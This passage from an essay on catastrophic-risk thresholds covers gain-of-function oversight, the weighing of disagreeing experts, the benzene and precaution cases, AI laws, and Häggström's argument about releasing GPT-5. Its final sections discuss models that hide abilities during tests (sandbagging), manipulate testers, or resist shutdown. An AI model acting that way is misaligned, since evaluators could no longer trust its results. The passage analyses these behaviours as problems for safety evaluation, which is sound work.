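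The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. The assessment cost $1.1 million and ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes it as a comparative study of how much riskier modified viruses are than natural ones. This was sensible, because comparing two viruses in the same laboratory is easier than estimating how often laboratories have accidents, but a comparison cannot show whether the total risk is acceptable.

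Gryphon also produced some absolute figures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) reports that, for seasonal influenza, Gryphon expected about 2% of laboratory infections to cause a local outbreak and about 20% of those outbreaks to become pandemics. One infection would therefore have a 0.4% chance of causing a pandemic, compared with 5% to 60% in Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and at most 0.003% in Fouchier's. With Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate, Gryphon's figure would mean one pandemic in about 125,000 laboratory-years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, a far smaller disagreement than the original one.

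The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) explains that the board advised on the study's design. The board also used the study in advising the government. Nobody expected the study to settle the decision. At a National Academies symposium, the risk analyst Charles Haas had said that science alone cannot determine which risks are acceptable.

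The Department of Health and Human Services published a new framework in December 2017, and the pause ended. Officials had planned a one-year review, but it took more than three years. Under the framework, experiments needed special review if they would enhance a pathogen that was "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", among other conditions. Officials did not specify what probability counted as "likely". *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* adds that the department later approved new experiments without telling the public.

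Another policy followed in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* gives May 2025 as the policy's starting date and calls the outlook uncertain under the new administration. The current rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which officials released on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The 2026 policy replaces the earlier ones and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that could seriously damage society and that aims at, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful.

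The phrase "substantial risk" comes without a number here too. It refers to the chance that the experiment will produce a dangerous organism, whereas Fouchier and his critics argued about the danger of the organism escaping. This makes the rule easier to apply, because experts who disagree widely about accidents may well agree about what an experiment is likely to produce. For the escape and its consequences, the rule requires only that serious harm "could" result.

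Research that might meet the definition can get federal money only after an independent panel has confirmed that it does not. The policy's test for "potential" is whether relevant experts would generally expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes they think possible but highly unlikely. The policy has no rule for cases in which experts are evenly split on whether to expect the outcome. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded work continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. They have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue the guidance. The ban mostly does not cover privately funded research. Some specialists argue in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for natural outbreaks.

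Officials never chose a maximum acceptable probability of a pandemic. In 2014, accidents and an unresolved dispute led them to stop the work and investigate. In 2026 they went further and decided that the possible benefits of a whole category of research do not outweigh its risks, again without giving an estimate of either.

### What disagreement can show

Someone who thinks the experts' dispute makes the experiments a substantial risk may be making any of three claims, which need separate arguments. They may mean that officials should raise their estimate of the danger, that officials should be more cautious than the estimate alone would require, or that someone should investigate before the work continues.

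Take the estimate first. Suppose an official thinks there is a chance *w* that a group of experts is right, and that the group puts the probability of disaster at *q*. If *p* is the official's probability on the assumption that the group is wrong, then

P(disaster) = w × q + (1 − w) × p.

Because *p* cannot be negative, the total is at least *w* × *q*. If the official gives a 10% weight to people who say 25%, the probability is at least 2.5%, so the risk is substantial under a 1% threshold. To stay below 1%, the official must give those people a weight of less than 4%. Giving a 10% weight to people who say zero barely helps the official decide, because *p* can be as high as 100% and the total can therefore be as high as 90%. To get below 1% by relying on people who say zero, the official may have to give them a weight of more than 99%.

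Disagreement can also lower the probability. Someone who starts at 50% and gives a 10% weight to people who say zero should move down to 45%. Pessimists have more influence here only because the threshold is close to zero. The minimum also depends on averaging probabilities. An official who starts at 0.01% and combines odds instead, with the same 10% weight on 25%, ends up at only about 0.02%. Averaging is the right method if the weight is the chance that the other experts are correct.

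An official who trusts Fouchier nine times as much as his critics on the virus experiments would still give the critics' view a 10% weight. Even with the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the probability of a pandemic would then be at least 0.001% per laboratory-year, over 300,000 times Fouchier's figure. If a pandemic killed 17 million people, the expected toll would be about 170 deaths per laboratory-year. Most people would want a good reason for running such a risk, so in this case a minority view that deserves some credence is enough to make the risk substantial.

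It is harder to show that disagreement justifies extra caution on top of this. In Selgelid's example, refraining from an experiment leads to 10 million expected deaths from natural influenza. Going ahead leads to 9.66 million, because the research may improve control measures, but it adds a 0.06% chance of an accident or attack that kills 2.5 billion people. A cautious government might reasonably refuse. But nobody in the example disagrees about the probabilities, and the reason for caution is the size of the worst outcome. To treat disagreement as a further reason, the government would have to accept something like ambiguity aversion and apply the same attitude to the benefits, which are just as disputed.

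The case for investigating first is stronger because it doesn't require deciding beforehand which experts are right or taking a special attitude to uncertainty. An inquiry is worthwhile if its results might change the decision and waiting would do less harm than a mistake. Researchers can usually postpone an experiment for a year, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Similarly, the doctor who wrapped his patient in kerosene-soaked flannels could have consulted a book first. However, a natural pandemic might arrive during the delay, and opponents of the research could keep asking for one more study. A duty to investigate therefore needs a deadline and some agreement about which findings would allow the work to resume. This duty doesn't make the risk substantial, but it does make ignorance a poor excuse for going ahead.

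### Who deserves any weight

An obvious objection to the minimum is that it assumes an answer to the question the experts dispute. Fouchier thinks his critics are wrong, so he would not give them a 10% chance of being right. Philosophers discuss this problem as peer disagreement, meaning disagreement between people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill evenly and work out the share in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should become less confident. Neither can say "my friend must have made the mistake, because I got $43", since anyone could dismiss any disagreement that way. They have to judge each other's reliability on grounds that don't depend on the disputed calculation.

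Officials can use the same principle to choose weights by asking who has relevant training, whose past estimates were accurate, who has a stake in the answer and who has shown their working. Lipsitch and Inglesby do well enough on these tests that it would be hard to justify giving them almost no weight. Officials can also use the tests to dismiss some opinions. If the friend had announced a share of $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen would not ask anyone to average that figure with their own.

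Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that what the evidence supports still matters. If one friend added correctly and the other slipped, the evidence supports only the first friend's answer, even if neither of them knows it. This objection is useful because officials who only count and weigh opinions may never look at the arguments. In the virus dispute, anyone can examine Fouchier's factors one by one and find that several depend on the same assumption. That finding is better evidence than his reputation or his critics' reputations. But someone who has checked the steps may have made a mistake too, so checking can justify giving the other side's opinion less weight, but not ignoring it.

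Experts' opinions are also not independent of one another. If fifty virologists sign a letter after reading the same article, they may be repeating one argument fifty times, and officials should then count it once. The extra signatures add less weight than fifty independent opinions would, but the minimum probability stays the same. If one well-supported argument deserves 10% weight, the probability is at least 2.5% whether one person or fifty people hold it.

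People can also raise false alarms to win funding, attention or a ban on a rival's product, or offer false reassurance, as tobacco companies did for decades. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in the field he was defending and held a related patent, while his critics had already campaigned against the experiments. This supports Lipsitch and Inglesby's proposal that people with no personal stake should direct the assessment, though it doesn't show that either side was insincere.

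A field may attract people who already share a view of its risks, without anyone intending it. Few people spend a career making viruses more transmissible if they think it could kill millions, and people who think such work is safe rarely join an organisation that campaigns against it. Agreement within either group is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the work is. The remedy is to give both groups' opinions less weight and look for competent outsiders, though they often know less about the subject.

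The last objection is that any danger could become substantial if someone asserted it confidently enough. Suppose a man says there is a 25% chance that a new soft drink will end civilisation. With a threshold of 1%, his claim would need a 4% weight to make the risk substantial, and a claim with no mechanism or data deserves far less. With a threshold of one in a million, which some would consider high for human extinction, a weight of four in a million is enough, and few of us can be that sure that a stranger is wrong. As with the dropped pencil, the opposite choice seems just as likely to end civilisation. But the objection still has some force for very low thresholds, and an official who uses one will need a standard of evidence that a claim must meet before it gets any weight.

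### A dispute about theory

Fouchier and his critics both calculated the risk by multiplying the chance of an infection by the chance that it spreads, but they disagreed about the numbers. Better accident records or a study of unnoticed exposures could settle much of that disagreement. AI experts have no shared equation because they disagree about what sort of thing advanced AI will be.

Field's survey shows how far this disagreement extends. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. For the statement that existing methods can produce AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists, safety researchers averaged 3.6 and the other two groups about 2.3. The sample included few safety researchers,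 so the exact averages mean little. Safety researchers knew more than the others about theories of AI risk but slightly less about standard machine learning, so it is not obvious which group should count as the experts.

Adam Elga, the critic of imprecise probabilities, thinks that people should generally give equal weight to those they consider their peers. In large, messy disputes, however, opponents also disagree about many related questions, so each has reason to think the other's judgement is worse. A developer could use this argument to deny that safety researchers are its peers, but safety researchers could also use it to dismiss the developer, and any closed group could use it to dismiss everyone else. Denying that they are peers also wouldn't be nearly enough to keep the developer below the threshold. A peer would get a weight of 50%, and a weight of only 4% on the 25% estimate typical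 of AI safety leaders is already enough for a 1% risk.

People sometimes give their opponents less weight than that. In the eight-week exchange between worried experts and sceptics in 2023, the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. If both groups were averaging, the sceptics gave the other side's estimate an extra weight of about 0.08%, and the worried group gave the sceptics' about 20%. On the log-odds scale, the two groups moved by similar amounts, about 3% and 5% of the distance between them, so the sceptics look much more stubborn only if we assume averaging. They may also have allowed for the other side's views before the exercise began. They had good forecasting records and had heard the arguments, so they had better grounds than most for giving those views little weight. Their records are weaker evidence, however, of who is right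 about a disputed theory.

A developer with an estimate of 0.1% is in a weaker position, since it has a financial interest in the answer and no comparable record. It should treat the risk as substantial at a 1% threshold unless it can explain, without assuming its own theory, why the people who estimate 25% are at least 96% likely to be wrong.

The duty to investigate also applies to AI, but there it is harder to know when an investigation is complete. Researchers can test whether current systems resist being switched off or hide what they are doing, and the results bear on whether AI is more like a tool or an agent. But a sceptic can reply that a system that misbehaves is only copying stories about misbehaving machines, and a pessimist can reply that one that behaves well is not yet capable enough to be dangerous. Both replies may be reasonable. So before a test, each side should say which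 results would change its estimate of the risk, and by how much. If neither side can name any, more testing of that kind will not resolve the dispute.

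## The benzene ruling: precaution and who must prove the risk

When experts cannot settle how dangerous something is, the decision often depends on which side has to prove its case. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, a dispute about benzene, a chemical in petrol and many solvents. Benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but nobody knew how often it did so at the low doses breathed by most of the workers exposed to it.

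### A limit of one part per million

The federal limit for benzene in workplace air was 10 parts per million (ppm), which government researchers had thought low enough to prevent the other blood diseases that benzene causes. In 1977 those researchers reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then cut the limit to 1 ppm. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve, so it did not try to show that 10 ppm was dangerous.

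Industry sued and won by five votes to four, though the five justices did not agree on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that a "safe" workplace need not be free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk, a threshold much like "substantial risk", before tightening a limit. Stevens and two other justices added that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that such a risk existed.

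Stevens wrote that if the odds are one in a billion that someone will die of cancer from taking a drink of chlorinated water, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The second risk looks a million times larger, but it comes from repeated exposure, while the first comes from a single drink. Someone who has five drinks a day for seventy years takes about 128,000 drinks, which at one in a billion each adds up to a risk of about one in 7,800. That is only about eight times smaller than the risk that might justify regulation. An AI developer could make a risk look small in the same way, by stating it per month or per model.

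The industry's own evidence also looks different over a lifetime. One of its witnesses testified that the existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, each worker's risk would be up to

(2 / 30,000) × (45 / 6) = 1 / 2,000.

That is half the risk in Stevens's second example. OSHA could have argued that even this risk was significant, but it rejected the estimate and said it had to choose the most protective limit regardless.

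Stevens wrote that his test was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could decide what counted as significant, did not need to calculate an exact probability, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with three others, thought the test still demanded too much. OSHA had found that the new limit might save many lives or only a few, and that even a rough estimate would require assumptions that many doctors would find absurd. Marshall argued that if the government had to prove significance before regulating, workers would bear the burden of the uncertainty.

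OSHA did set the limit at 1 ppm in 1987, after estimating the risk. So the ruling did not leave the government powerless, as Marshall had feared it might, but for most of a decade after it, employers could lawfully expose workers to ten times as much benzene.

It is possible to work out when "more likely than not" is a sensible standard. Let *p* be the probability that a risk is significant, *C* the cost of regulating if it is not, and *H* the harm from failing to regulate if it is. Regulating does less damage on average if

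p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H).

If regulating needlessly and failing to regulate a significant risk are equally bad, the required probability is 50%, as the plurality said. If failing to regulate is 99 times worse, the required probability is 1%, so the plurality's standard is hard to defend for extinction. Suppose an official gives 40% weight to the safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 90%, and 60% weight to the view that there is no risk. The overall chance of extinction is 36%, but the official could not act under the plurality's standard, because the probability that the risk is significant is only 40%.

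### Lead in petrol and antibiotics in animal feed

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had applied a more flexible test under a different statute in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and it wanted to reduce the lead in petrol. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, but people also swallowed lead in their food, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Lead in the blood is the same whatever its source, so nobody could isolate the harm from cars.

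The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm. Five of the nine judges disagreed, pointing out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. They also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a lower probability is enough when the harm is worse.

The judges relied on an earlier case, *Reserve Mining*, about a company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. Only an unproved medical theory suggested that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. The court ordered the company to stop because cancer is so serious, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was somewhat remote. The EPA similarly phased in its limit on lead over five years.

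This approach fits the formula above, in which the required probability falls as *H* rises. Its weakness is that the judges set no minimum probability. If the harm is extinction, a regulator might claim that any story about how it could happen is enough.

European judges set a minimum of sorts in 2002. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how the drug company Pfizer challenged the European Union's ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drug and pass this resistance on to human infections. The EU's scientific committee saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm, and said that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats as further evidence that resistance could spread. The committee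 said the study added nothing new, but the EU still banned the drug.

The court ruled against Pfizer. It held that officials do not need conclusive proof that a risk is real, but may not take "a purely hypothetical approach" based on conjecture. They must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as they can. They may reject their advisers' conclusions only if they give reasons of at least equal scientific quality. Elected authorities decide how much risk society should accept, and Segnana agrees with the court that scientists have no mandate to make that decision.

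The same test might exclude a purely theoretical argument that a future AI will have destructive goals. Experiments in which today's systems hide what they are doing would be stronger evidence. Like the rat study, they could show that one step towards disaster is possible without showing that the disaster will happen. The court did not say how many steps officials need evidence for, and an argument that relies on many untested steps may still be conjecture.

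### The parts of a precautionary principle

A precautionary principle lets or requires people to act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a general form from the economist Alan Randall, in which the response must be stronger than *R* once the evidence of danger passes *E* and the danger is worse than *T*. All three levels can be adjusted, so versions of the principle can be very different. One might require a ban whenever irreversible harm is possible, while another might require a safer substitute, if feasible, when there is some scientific evidence of harm.

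The two best-known versions differ in all three parts.

| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Response | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures |
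| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls weak versions of the precautionary principle, like the Rio Declaration's, trivial because no reasonable person insists on certainty before taking precautions. But companies and governments have often cited a lack of proof as a reason to wait, as they did with asbestos. Companies in the lead industry asked judges to require proof of actual harm. A rule that excludes this argument is weak, but it would have made a difference.

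The Wingspread version would do more, because it reverses the burden of proof. The more reasonable interpretation is that a company must show its product is safe to some stated standard. Critics sometimes take it to mean that the company must prove the product completely safe, which would stop almost any innovation. One advantage of reversing the burden is that it gives the company a reason to study the dangers, which it may prefer not to do if its product is legal until someone else shows that it is harmful.

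The two sides can also share the burden of proof. Critics would first have to produce some evidence of serious harm, and the company would then have to supply information about its product. This seems fairer for AI, where outsiders can make a general case for concern but only the developer has full access to the system and its test results. The standard of proof would still matter, because no developer could show that the chance of extinction is below one in a billion, and a rule requiring this would amount to a ban.

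### Planning for the worst case

Some philosophers interpret the precautionary principle as the maxmin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. As a general rule this is too cautious. Suppose one policy could produce a result worth 7 or 6, and another a result worth 15 or 5. Under the maxmin rule we would choose the first policy, even though the second's best result is 8 higher and its worst is only 1 lower.

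The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should reason from the worst case only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

- They do not know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are very insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

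Gardiner uses insurance as an everyday example. A family might have no idea how likely a fire is, but it can easily afford the policy and could not cope with losing its home.

Daniel Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe and costs almost nothing, nearly every theory recommends it. Greg Bognar, for example, found that treating unknown outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility leads to the same choice in such cases. Policymakers usually face harder trade-offs, and Gardiner's principle gives them little guidance when a precaution is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing that no single rule can capture what careful people do. It describes several practices from navigation and argues that they match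 our intuitions better.

These are good reasons not to treat Gardiner's principle as a complete guide, but it can still help identify what people disagree about. Gardiner thinks people who argue about precautions against climate change mostly disagree about whether his conditions hold, for example which outcomes are unacceptable.

Sunstein criticized other versions of the precautionary principle but defended one for catastrophes in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that when regulators cannot assign probabilities, they should identify the worst cases and choose the policy that eliminates the worst of them. They should also consider what the policy costs, who pays, and whether it creates serious dangers of its own. Unlike Gardiner, Sunstein allows for precautions that give up something valuable. This makes his version more useful for real decisions, but regulators must then judge how much to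 give up without knowing the probability of the catastrophe.

It can even be unclear which option is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover by itself, or might fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17, because the lake might die anyway. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, so under the maxmin rule we should do nothing.

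Someone might instead want to minimise regret, the difference between what they got and the best they could have had. If they do nothing and the chemical would have worked, they end up with −12 instead of −5, a regret of 7. If they add it needlessly, their regret is only 5, so they should add it. Two people who both want to be careful about AI could disagree in the same way if one wants to avoid the worst outcome and the other wants to avoid the largest regret.

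### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein objects to strong precautionary principles mainly because they are paralysing. If a government must prevent every possible risk to health, it can neither permit a new drug, which could have side effects, nor ban it, since patients could die without it.

One reply is that the principle should apply only above some minimum level of evidence. Steel points out that this is not enough, because the evidence against the precaution may reach the same level. Per Sandin suggests considering only the danger that matters in context. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would then be taking a precaution, even if the prescription also encourages resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this too, because there is no good reason to ignore a serious side effect. In the Pfizer case, for example, the danger came from the use of antibiotics.

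Steel's own solution is to require proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Regulators first choose a level of safety to aim for, then look for the lowest standard of evidence they can apply consistently, so that they do not wait for more proof than necessary.

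The principle "ban anything that might conceivably cause extinction" would forbid advanced AI. It would also forbid banning AI, because a ban might leave humanity without the technology to stop an engineered pandemic, so the principle fails the consistency test. Regulators could require stronger evidence, such as a detailed account of how the disaster would happen and experiments supporting some of the steps. If only the danger from AI meets that standard, they can justify a ban. If both dangers meet it, they have to look for a precaution with much less risk of causing a catastrophe, such as testing systems before release.

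Consistency rules out some drastic measures. Steel suggests that no version of the precautionary principle could justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq if every version that recommended the war would also have recommended against it. But his test requires much judgement, because people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which dangers meet the standard of evidence.

### Does it collapse into Pascal's wager?

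A different objection applies to principles that ignore probability. The philosopher Neil Manson describes a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain why Manson compares it to Pascal's wager. Belief in God may not be the safe choice, because for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe out of self-interest and rewards those who follow the evidence.

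Precautions can backfire in a similar way. In Manson's example, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarist governments to power and lead to nuclear war. If a harm only has to be possible, the precautionary principle forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

In an early workshop draft, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) replies that this problem depends on infinite stakes. Even a tiny chance of an infinite loss has an infinite expected loss, so all options look equally bad. Human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter. Suppose that high emissions have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and cutting them has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an equally bad one. High emissions are then a thousand times as dangerous, and Manson's story about nuclear war gives us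 no reason to hesitate to cut them.

Rendall also argues that we should not simply act on the theory we find most plausible. Suppose one adviser says that your house has a one-in-10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says one in 1,000. You think the first is 60% likely to be right. Insurance costs $200 and would pay out $500,000. If you trusted only the first adviser, the insurance would be worth $50 and you would not buy it. Counting both, it is worth

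(0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001) × $500,000 = $230,

so you should.

Rendall's answer to the comparison with Pascal is convincing, but it brings back probabilities, and Manson's catastrophe principle was attractive because it did not require any. Rendall can reply that we often need only compare the risks of acting and not acting. For most actions, as with the dropped pencil, these risks cancel out. Climate change is different because scientists understand how higher emissions cause harm. Rendall would therefore limit special precautions to a small number of apocalyptic risks.

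AI is a harder case than climate change. There are detailed accounts of how it could cause extinction, but experts disagree about the theory behind them. Accounts of how stopping AI could cause extinction are generally less direct, because they also require some other disaster that AI would have prevented. This is a reason to think building AI is the more dangerous option, but we cannot infer from it how much more dangerous. If the typical AI researcher's 5% estimate is even roughly right, the argument for precaution does not depend on the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspicious.

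### Does AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

The first condition seems to hold, since estimates of extinction risk from AI are very insecure. So does the third, because extinction is unacceptable to almost everyone. The fourth is disputed. Many AI researchers think extinction is a realistic outcome, while some sceptics regard it as science fiction. But a threat can be realistic without being likely, so to reject this condition sceptics would have to show that the arguments for the danger are implausible.

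Gardiner's second condition is the most difficult. It is easiest to apply to a single decision-maker, such as the family buying insurance, but billions of people will differ in how much they care about the potential benefits of advanced AI. A healthy person with a comfortable life might give up those benefits without much regret, but someone with an incurable disease that AI might help to treat would not.

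People who favour a pause can answer that a pause would only postpone AI's benefits. Suppose AI would save five million lives a year. A ten-year pause would mean 50 million more deaths, about 0.6% of the world's population. If we count only the deaths of people alive today, the pause would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. This is a strong argument for anyone who thinks that the risk is 5% and that a pause would remove much of it. But it depends on a probability, and Gardiner's principle was supposed to work without one.

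Another answer is that some losses are too terrible for any benefit to make up for, which is how Jonathan Aldred interprets the second condition. On that view, the sick person's interest in a cure is real but cannot justify risking everyone's life. This doesn't settle the matter, because stopping AI wouldn't guarantee humanity's survival. If one company stops, others may continue, and even a worldwide ban would leave other threats that AI might have helped to prevent.

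Gardiner's conditions are therefore hard to meet together for AI. Safety tests and short delays give up little but do not guarantee that people will avoid a catastrophe, while a permanent worldwide ban comes closer to a guarantee but gives up a great deal. His principle does not clearly support either approach. Sunstein's and Steel's versions at least support the tests and short delays, since a precaution can be worth taking even if it only makes a catastrophe less likely.

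### Who must show what under AI laws

Legislators writing AI laws also have to choose threshold words, and so far they have avoided numerical probabilities. The table compares two American state laws, the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice, and a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026. The bill's details come from The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

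| Law or bill | Threshold | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | A "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Large developers must assess this risk and publish their safety plans. The state must prove that a developer broke these duties. |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | An "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Developers could not release a model above the threshold. The state would have had to prove a violation. |
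| EU AI Act (2024) | "Systemic risk", including reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or safety on a large scale | The law presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers may argue that theirs is an exception, and otherwise must assess and reduce the risk. |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Risk that is not "acceptable" | Developers who sign set their own criteria, explain them to regulators, and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. |
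| Anthropic's bill (2026) | An imminent catastrophic risk | The government must convince a court before it can block a model. |

New York's version came closest to directly banning unjustifiable risks. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act drops the ban on release and relies instead on published safety plans and incident reports. In both states, a developer that follows its plan and reports honestly can release a model that outside experts consider very dangerous.

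The European presumption resembles OSHA's policy on carcinogens. OSHA presumed that any dose was harmful unless industry proved otherwise, and the EU presumes that any model above a certain size has systemic risk unless its developer can show that it is an exception. OSHA lost because Congress had not given it the power to shift the burden, though Stevens acknowledged that Congress had done so in other laws on toxic substances. European legislators wrote the presumption into the AI Act itself, so that objection would not apply. The consequences are also milder, because a developer that fails to rebut the presumption must manage the risk but can still sell the model.

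The code of practice explicitly recognises the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. But it lets each developer decide what risk is acceptable, whereas the judges in the Pfizer case left that to public authorities. European regulators can still challenge a developer's reasoning, and under the AI Act they can require further safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". This standard is close to the one in the Pfizer case, since it requires more than a hypothetical risk but less than proof.

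None of these texts explains how the required probability should change as the harm gets worse. California's definition covers both an accident that kills 51 people and one that kills everyone, about 160 million times as many. If a court followed the reasoning in the lead case, a much smaller probability would count as "material" for extinction than for 51 deaths. If it instead treated "material" as a fixed probability threshold, the engineer's 0.01% might not count.

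Anthropic's bill would place the heaviest burden on the government. Like OSHA in the benzene case, officials would have to show the risk before they could act, and they would also have to show that it was imminent. Supporters can say that this protects companies from officials who act on speculation. But a government that could prove a 10% chance of extinction within ten years might still lose, because a judge could decide that a danger spread over a decade is not imminent. If officials waited until the danger was imminent, blocking the model might no longer help, especially if the developer was already using it internally.

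## The release of GPT-5: how much extinction risk is tolerable

Legislators have avoided saying how small the chance of an AI catastrophe must be to be tolerable, but several writers have tried. In a paper dated August 6, 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, the mathematician Olle Häggström asked whether Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, would be right to release it.

### A taxi at an opening bridge

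Häggström compares the decision to a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives, and a bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes, but nearly everybody would refuse because the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

With GPT-5, nobody knew the probability of disaster, and there was far more to gain and to lose than in the taxi. The driver also asks his passengers for consent, whereas Altman did not ask the world's eight billion people. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. His argument is convincing about consent but less so about the stakes, because the benefits are larger too. A passenger who would not risk a 1% chance of death to save five minutes might accept it for a treatment that cured a serious illness. The comparison therefore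 depends partly on how much a better AI model benefits each person it endangers.

Häggström declines to say what chance of extinction would be acceptable, except that it is far above one in 10^30 and far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. (He seems to mean the risk from continued AI development, not from GPT-5 alone.) He wants developers to show before release that the risk is small. This gives the task of showing it to the people who have the evidence, but the requirement is incomplete without a numerical limit. Showing that the risk is below 1% would be enough if the limit were 2%, but not if it were one in a million.

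### Can testing show that the risk is small?

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, set out tests for four dangerous abilities: hacking, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting autonomously. Testers rated each ability from low to critical, and the highest rating determined whether OpenAI could release the model.

Häggström gives three reasons why passing the tests is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Testers can try only some of the situations in which a model will be used, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 version of the framework lists sandbagging among the abilities it does not yet test for. Finally, testers have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe, and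 a model that is dangerously good at manipulation could manipulate them.

He concludes that testing is largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless, since the results are reliable only if the model is not deceiving the testers. This goes too far. A model that fails a test has revealed a danger, whatever else it may be hiding, and a pass is at least weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of being catastrophically dangerous, that harmless models always pass, and that dangerous ones pass half the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

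0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 1%.

To bring the risk down to one in a million, the tests would have to catch all but about one in 20,000 dangerous models. Testing can therefore help a developer meet a limit of 1%, but it helps little with a very low one.

### After the release

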